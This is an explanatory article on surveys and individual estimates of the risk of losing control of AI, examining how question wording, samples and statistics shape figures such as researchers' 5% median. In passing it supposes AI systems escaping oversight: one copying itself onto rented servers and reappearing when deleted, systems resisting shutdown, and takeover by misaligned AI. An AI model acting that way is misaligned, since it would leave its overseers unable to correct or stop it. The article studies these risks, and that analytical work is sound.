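# Surveys of experts and the public on the risk of losing control of AI, and how their estimates bear on policy

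## What is being estimated, and who is asked

Estimates of the risk of losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) are numbers that people give in surveys, forecasting projects and press interviews for how likely it is that advanced AI systems will escape human control, or that AI will wipe out humanity. Computer scientists have polled each other about these risks since the 1970s. Since 2023, campaigners, company heads and legislators have quoted the estimates in arguments over pauses, laws and treaties.

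The answers differ widely. In a September 2026 post that Fortune (2026) quoted, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported in 2024 that Yann LeCun, whom reporters call a godfather of AI, had put the chance of doom below 0.01%.

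The two figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but Hubinger and LeCun answered different questions. Hubinger estimated the probability of one outcome by a deadline. LeCun's figure, the lower of the two, has no deadline and is for "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. TechRadar took that to include AI taking over the planet. A longer period and a wider range of outcomes should both raise an estimate, so the two disagree by more than the gap between their figures. In other cases, people who agree about the future give different numbers because they have different events in mind.

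### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. Published definitions mostly agree that the systems must be outside human control, but differ on whether people must be unable to regain it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose definition is reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but doesn't specify whether they can regain it. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, because its list of qualifying behavior includes operating beyond the scope that designers or operators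 intended. Read literally, that would include a coding assistant editing the wrong file, which is certain to happen.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared such definitions for the safety organization Apollo Research, fear that loose wording will produce false alarms. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm, but people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to end, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and they give human extinction as their example.

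Losing control of AI need not kill anyone. An AI system might copy itself onto rented servers in forty countries and pay for them by doing small programming jobs online, with two new copies appearing whenever engineers delete one. Even if it hurt nobody, people would have permanently lost control of it, so the case would count in a survey about loss of control but not in one about extinction. (It has no obvious place in the scheme of Stix and colleagues, because it lasts too long for "bounded" and is too mild for "strict".) Misuse, meanwhile, can kill millions without any loss of control. A small group might make a deadly pathogen with the help of an obedient AI model that did what its users told it to do and that its developer could have switched off at any moment.

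Survey questions often combine misuse and loss of control, which journalists tend to treat as separate risks, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* does. A much-quoted question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers is how likely progress in AI is to lead, through any cause, to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI language models and then asked each for the most likely cause, with four options: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures inside organizations, and rogue AI, meaning loss of control. The models chose rogue AI in 88% of their answers. Kauk grants that the models probably echo what humans have written, so their answers are poor evidence about the risk itself. But the follow-up question did separate the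 causes, and human respondents could answer it too. Some overlap will remain, since a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues discuss.

Definitions of loss of control differ in what they cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control to AI systems, as well as cases where the systems actively undermine it. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the idea to cases where AI disrupts things people care about, such as a reliable food supply, so that people lose control of them even though no AI system gains it. A respondent thinking of gradual dependence on AI can reasonably give a much higher estimate than one thinking of an AI revolt, and most questionnaires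 give no guidance on which to consider.

"Catastrophe" causes similar trouble. Some forecasting questions define it as a number of deaths, such as a tenth of humanity, which can be checked afterwards. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Permanent loss of control may or may not amount to one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that outcomes from which people cannot recover control will vary in severity and will not always end in extinction or catastrophe. So a respondent to the 2023 question who thinks extinction is almost impossible, but sees a one-in-three chance that humanity will live on under AI systems it cannot overrule, should answer about 33%. A headline writer may then misreport that answer as a 33% chance of extinction.

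### What kind of number it is

Estimates of the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that represent how strongly a person believes an event will happen. Someone who says 10% claims to be about as confident of the event as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can calculate this risk from past frequency, because the event has not happened and, in the worst version, can happen only once. An airline's accident rate, by contrast, can be calculated by dividing the number of crashes by the number of flights.

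Waiting will do little to show which estimates of extinction risk are more accurate, because nobody would be left to compare them if extinction happened, and survival is only weak evidence for the lower estimates. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and ten years pass without it. The first person had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. An observer who began with equal trust in both would now give the second person's estimate a 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%, chance of being the right one, up from 50%.

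Laboratory tests of AI systems do not show how often loss of control would occur. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded published experiments on behavior that could lead to loss of control and reached a verdict of "weak plausibility". The paper attributes that verdict to the immaturity of the tests and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts to what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them, none of which present-day tests can determine.

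Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article also reports that inside AI laboratories, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. These figures are hard to use because the same 10% in a table could come from someone who assigned a probability to each step of an argument or from someone who meant roughly "I can't rule it out".

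Surveys summarize many such numbers as one, usually a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% but the mean is 17.2%, because the one very high answer raises the mean but not the median. Answers to the 2023 question show a similar gap. For the 1,321 researchers who answered it, Kauk reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. An advocate can therefore choose between "researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%", and either accurately describes the same set of answers.

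A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is if something else happens first. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave a conditional view that month, which Axios quoted. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything) if they build it without more robust alignment. The further claim that "most people could die" is conditional on that loss of control.

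A risk estimate depends heavily on the conditions attached to it. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that companies build superintelligence without adequate safeguards, a 40% chance that people lose control of it if companies do, and a 25% chance that most people die if people lose control. Her unconditional probability of losing control by this route is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and of mass death by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. If a reporter asked Alice for "the risk", she could truthfully answer 40%, 20% or 5%.

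### Who gives the answers

Four groups supply most of the estimates. AI researchers know how the systems work, but building a technology does not train them to predict its effects on society. Forecasters include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They have shown this skill only on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Kauk notes that superforecasters' and subject experts' estimates of this risk have differed by roughly a factor of ten.

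Officials and company leaders may see things the others cannot, such as intelligence reports or unreleased models. They also have more reason to watch their words. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives tone down their phrasing for the press and express fear in private. Others suspect instead that executives talk up the danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Leaders also seldom define their terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many different outcomes.

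The public is the largest group and has the least technical knowledge, but its answers matter because citizens bear the risk and elect the people who set policy.

The choice of group can affect an estimate more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the 2023 question for the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample. The organizers also added "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges where the original had asked for a number, and ran their survey more than two years later, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the audience.

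### From a 1972 poll to p(doom)

In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Some of them rated, in words rather than percentages, the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers. Their questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such a machine. The median was 2040 and the mean 2081. The form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late guesses could pull the mean far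 above the median.

For the question on impact, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18%.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
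| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The 18% depends heavily on who responded. About two-thirds of the answers came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, who were more worried than the other respondents. Counting the four groups equally would give 14%, and the most-cited authors alone gave 8%. Some critics refused to take part, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected the machines to arrive later, but three answers are too few to settle that, and the check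 concerned dates rather than danger. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perceptions and did not offer the results as well-founded predictions.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues carried out the first large survey of machine-learning authors. They chose people who had published at leading conferences, which avoided the worst problems of surveying guests at one's own conference. The 2023 survey used the same selection method and included 2,778 researchers.

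The term p(doom) seems to go back to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong by the programmer Tim Tyler, who was wondering why people so consistently *overestimated* the chance of doom. For years it was a half-joking shorthand among people who worried about AI. It spread in 2023, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, when Hinton and other well-known scientists began to warn the public. The shorthand leaves out the outcome, the deadline and the conditions. For example, Christiano estimated that year a chance of about 50% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI takes over. Lists that allow one number per person give Christiano's as 50%.

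An estimate goes through several steps before it bears on a law. Someone words the question and chooses whom to ask. Respondents answer alone, or in panels where they read each other's reasons and revise their answers. An analyst reduces the answers to one figure and judges how far to trust it. Pollsters survey the public, and campaigners present the experts' figure to voters and legislators, who may or may not change their views. A government that believes the figure must still compare it with an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would go ahead anyway. If it wants restraint, it must also find out whether its rivals, given their own estimates and thresholds, would accept the same limit. Throughout this process, the figure competes with jobs, power bills and data centers for political attention.

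## Surveys of AI researchers and leaders: how the question and the sample set the number

The much-quoted 5%, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four rounds of it, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is the latest with published results, so the figure is three years old. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked a web forum for something newer, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". That October, Grace still listed them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. They do not seem to have appeared since.

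Researchers' opinions may have changed considerably since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't measure any change, but the new result is reason enough to treat the 2023 numbers as a record of what researchers thought in the year GPT-4 came out.

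### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) took part. For the 2022 round, the team had written to half the authors at only two of the venues and received 738 responses.

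The team first invited two pilot groups and offered $50 to one of them. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, since an invitation to a survey about extinction would mostly attract people who worry about it.

Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, which kept the questionnaire to about 16 minutes and let the team try different wordings on comparable groups. But nearly everyone answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

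The other question asked directly for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It had three wordings, and each respondent saw only one.

| Cause named in the question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "future AI advances", within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
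| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence (five outcomes) | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| High-level machine intelligence (five outcomes) | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two points. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. In the second case, we can learn little from their answers about how the risk is spread over time.

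The mean of 9% on the five-outcome question is odder, because the same people gave means of 14% to 19% when asked about extinction directly. The five-outcome question assumes that very powerful machines will exist, which should raise the estimate if it has any effect. Some respondents may class permanent disempowerment as bad instead of extremely bad. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may also lower the estimate, because it makes people think about good outcomes, which a question with a single blank does not. Whatever the reason, the format of the question changed the mean more than any change of wording did.

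The median estimates of extinction risk varied much less with wording than some other answers in the same survey. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines will outdo humans at all *tasks* by 2047. Their estimate for when machines could take over all *occupations* did not reach 50% until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

### Why a narrower risk got a higher number

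Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet in 2022 the median estimate was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the broader one. The medians were the same in 2023.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gaps in the two rounds taken together, although different people answered the two questions and more of the worried ones could have landed in the loss-of-control group. In 2022 the means were 4.8 points apart. Chance was a fair explanation for that round alone, because with groups this small and answers this scattered, it would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The 2023 groups were much bigger, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as their 3.2 points less than 1% of the time.

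Rounding partly explains why a change of wording can double the median. People asked for a probability tend to write 1, 5, 10 or 50, and hardly anyone writes 7, so the median jumps from one popular number to the next. Suppose 52 people out of 100 answer 5% or less and 48 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%, but if three people move from 5% to 10%, it doubles to 10%. Something similar happened in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more. The 51% must belong to the loss-of-control question, since it is the only one with a median of 10%. The doubled median therefore comes from a shift of at most ten respondents in a hundred. The means, which don't jump this way, differ by about a fifth.

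Naming a cause probably produced some of the remaining difference. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave a *higher* probability, although an earthquake is only one of the ways such a flood could happen. A specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. "Future AI advances" may bring to mind better chatbots and medical scans, whereas "human inability to control" AI already describes how things could go wrong.

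The questionnaire's wording may have led some people to misread it. A question about the probability of our inability to control AI "causing" extinction could mean "how likely is it that we lose control and die out as a result?" or "if we can't control these systems, how likely is it that we die out?" The second is a conditional forecast, which can properly be higher than the total risk. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of extinction if that happens, would answer 10% on the first reading and 50% on the second.

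Nobody can separate these explanations with the published data, because no respondent saw both questions. Asking the same people both questions would show whether they correct themselves once they notice the conflict. Asking for the total first and then for the share due to each cause would rule out the contradiction, and Kauk's follow-up question to language models took roughly this form. Until someone does this with researchers, it isn't clear whether the 10% is too high or the 5% too low.

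### Asking for a worry instead of a probability

A team at University College London (UCL) got a seemingly very different result. It asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Only 3% named advanced AI threatening human existence. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

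Karanam answers the question in the headline with "our survey suggests not" and contrasts the result with talk of "probabilities of doom". But the 3% is a share of respondents, while the 5% is the median probability estimate from a different survey. If a hundred researchers each put the probability of extinction at 5% and also saw AI-made misinformation doing damage every day, all of them might write "misinformation" when asked for their main worry. The UCL method would then find nobody whose main worry was extinction, while Grace's method would find a median of 5%.

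Grace and colleagues found both attitudes in their sample. Of the 1,345 respondents who rated eleven AI-related scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Across the whole sample, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was still at least 5%.

Karanam also divides the subject among several categories. Besides the 3% of answers on existential risk, 4% were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, and 1% were about the disempowerment of humans. Together these make up at most about 8% of answers, which is still a small minority, but Karanam's headline figure leaves out more than half of them.

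The UCL sample is probably the weaker of the two. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people invited took part, and the team dropped about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Still, an open question can reveal what a request for a percentage hides. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that people who give a probability when a survey asks for one may not otherwise treat the outcome as a real possibility. The UCL answers suggest that many of the researchers behind the 5% rarely think about extinction unless somebody brings it up, which matters for anyone who hopes the risk will lead researchers to press for new laws.

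### What happens when worried people answer

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The answers ran from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

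The median is five times that of the 2023 researchers, but the difference in respondents doesn't explain the whole gap. The summit question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. It specified "permanent" disempowerment, while Grace and colleagues asked about outcomes as severe as extinction. Some attendees explained how they had read the question. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped it.

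Selection must account for much of the rest. The organizers invited people because they work on such risks, and few people make a career out of a danger they think is negligible. The organizers say as much themselves. (Expertise isn't needed to get a high number, either. The mean in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was 50.5%, well above that of the professionals.)

Despite their high estimate of 25%, the attendees leaned slightly, on average, toward spending less of their community's effort on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people did not intend. They wanted much more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power. An advocate who cites the 25% in support of more alignment research would be citing people who mostly wanted the effort to go to other work.

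In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether people worry more about AI because they know more about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field also belonged to. Despite the title, Field didn't collect probabilities. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

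Many respondents didn't know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew such terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

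Field concludes that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. On this view, a researcher who learns why an AI system might resist being switched off sees a problem they had missed, and the 5% from a general sample is too low because most of the sample hasn't read the literature.

The causation could just as well run the other way. People who already fear AI read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the idea silly don't. An atheist could run a similar survey and find that people who know the Book of Revelation are more likely to fear the apocalypse. Joining a community may also teach people the terms and make them worried, without either causing the other.

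Field's data don show which of these explanations is right, and the pattern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Squaring it shows that this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of the correlation could come from the handful of safety researchers, who know the terms and strongly disagree that the risks are overstated.

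Field included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because just 87 people got far enough in the survey to be useful, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading teaches people little. A better test would follow students through a whole course on AI safety and compare them with applicants who were turned away by lottery.

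Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked for probabilities. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. They too note that people may think more about these impacts because they are already worried.

Field's survey also shows how little we can learn about probability from an agreement scale. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. That position is sensible, because a person can think the danger is 2%, that newspapers make it sound like 50%, and that researchers should take 2% very seriously.

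### Single numbers from well-known people

Reporters often skip the surveys and quote individuals. The figures below show how much their statements vary in what they cover.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None | 2023 |
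| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None | Cited in October 2026 |

Amodei's figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which cites it as evidence that company leaders see a threat from misaligned AI. But Amodei's phrase applies equally to an engineered plague, an AI-assisted war, or loss of control. The figures for Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and for Williams of OpenAI come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams's 70% is the highest figure in the table and has the shortest deadline. It is also conditional, so a reader who expects some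 regulation or a slowdown can't compare it with the others.

Lists of individual estimates tend to drop these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives one figure or range for each of eleven people, including Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Elon Musk at 10–30%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yann LeCun below 0.01%, all without dates or deadlines. It notes that definitions of "doom" vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which takes its list from Wikipedia, puts Hinton at 50%. Hinton has given both numbers. His personal impression is 50%, and he lowers it to 10–20% to allow for other experts who are less worried. In a BBC interview in December 2024, he applied the lower estimate to the next thirty years. Field cites a 2023 post with a figure of "below 1%" for LeCun, a ceiling a hundred times higher than the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

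Details also get lost in articles that criticize the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that p(doom) figures sound scientific but have no data behind them, and quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly. A few lines later, the article restates this as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which is four years away rather than ten.

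Even with perfect labels, a list of this kind would differ from a survey in how people are selected. A survey starts with a population, such as everyone who published at six venues, and counts those who didn't answer. A list includes only people who have given a number in public, which leaves out those who think the question is meaningless, and the compiler decides where to stop. If we take midpoints for the ranges in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and count figures such as "above 95%" as 95%, the eleven entries have a mean of about 41%. Leaving out the three highest, Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, lowers it to about 22%. Grace's team couldn't have selected people by their answers in this way, because it fixed its invitation list before it knew anyone's answer.

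A statement without a number can be more informative than a percentage in a table. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as saying in September 2026 that there was now a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement specifies the outcome and a rough time frame. A table of percentages can't include those details, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* still lists Christiano at 46%.

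### Do the surveys exaggerate?

The 2023 results led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from researchers, some of whom had been invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, because many seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

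Dietterich objected in particular that respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. That is true of the five-outcome question, but the three direct questions about extinction didn't require it and all produced higher means, so that assumption isn't what pushed the numbers up.

The worry that a questionnaire full of disasters makes people gloomy is harder to dismiss. In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This is a good design, but Grace doesn't report whether the two halves gave different answers. Van Erven's complaint is partly fair, although the loss-of-control wording did name a mechanism, and people gave higher estimates in response.

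Other critics object to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anybody, and that it would be strange to pay respondents about $100,000 to make the sample less biased and then bias it on purpose. I know of no test that could settle a question of motive, but there is little need for one because the questions and anonymized answers are public, and critics can look for slanted wording themselves.

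The low response rate is a more serious problem. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and guessed that other busy senior people would too, leaving a more junior sample. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't, and their figures partly support her guess. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. People in industry were only 61% as likely, but industry researchers and academics gave the same median of 5%. People from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%, so their lower response rate would pull the result down.

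None of this shows what the 85% who didn't respond believe, and their views wouldn't need to be very different to change the headline figure. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone on the list would drop below 5%.

Grace's best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. They had little reason to take part out of fear, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. An excess of worried respondents is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The evidence is weaker against bias from skeptics who decline on principle, as Dietterich did. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences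 they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down.

Respondents who write "5%" may not mean it. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace finds it hard to believe that researchers make an error of that size, since anyone who thinks the risk is tiny could write 0% or 1%. Respondents who have thought more about AI have probably also seen more examples of rare events, yet they give somewhat higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested whether such examples change AI researchers' estimates, though the experiment would be cheap.

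Grace concedes that the results don't show how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. The headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore went beyond what the survey measured.

Grace agrees that the estimates are rough and not reliable forecasts, but sees them as useful mainly for refuting the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the true median is 3% or 8%. Dietterich wants research that assesses each risk carefully, and suspects that most survey respondents do no such analysis. Nobody asks them to defend their number to someone who disagrees.

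## Panels that forecast and deliberate

Organizers of forecasting panels ask each member for a probability and written reasons, show members what the others wrote, and let everyone revise. Some also pay members for accuracy or for persuading others.

Panels take far more effort than one-off surveys, but they can catch mistakes that surveys miss. Written reasons show how people understood a question. If the researchers who saw the loss-of-control wording in 2023 had explained their answers, we would know how many of them took it for a conditional forecast. Feedback lets people who misread a definition or missed an argument correct themselves, and a reward encourages panelists to spend more than a few minutes on the question. When the same people answer again a year later, a change in the median reflects changed minds rather than a different sample.

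Deliberation can also make a panel's forecasts worse. Members may move toward the view of the majority, or of the most senior person present, without having learned anything. Many panels hide members' names for this reason.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasting contests usually score answers with a rule like the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

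Paying forecasters for accuracy does not work for the question of human extinction by 2100. The organizers would have to wait decades to pay anyone, and they could pay only if extinction had not happened. A forecaster who cared only about the money would therefore answer 0%, whatever they believed.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way around this. Organizers split forecasters with strong track records into two groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median answer, and pay more for closer predictions. They can calculate the payments as soon as both groups have answered. If you expect the other group to be careful and well informed, your best guess at its answer should also be your best guess at the truth.

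The method depends on people expecting effort from each other. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would say 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick web search, and 500 million after serious modeling. It is stable for all three to say 0, or for all three to say 100 million, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modeling, they can win only by doing it as well.

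That argument assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. This is doubtful for AI risk, since people who have studied the question for weeks still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The method can also go wrong when a forecaster thinks the other group is biased, because the forecaster's best answer is then the biased number. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are known to be well calibrated, but part of the dispute over AI risk is whether a record of forecasting elections and economic output carries over to it.

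Someone with private information also has a reason to withhold it. The paper's answer is to use big teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for a fact in an obscure foreign-language article, but not for what an engineer knows from seeing an unreleased AI model, because the others have no way to find it out.

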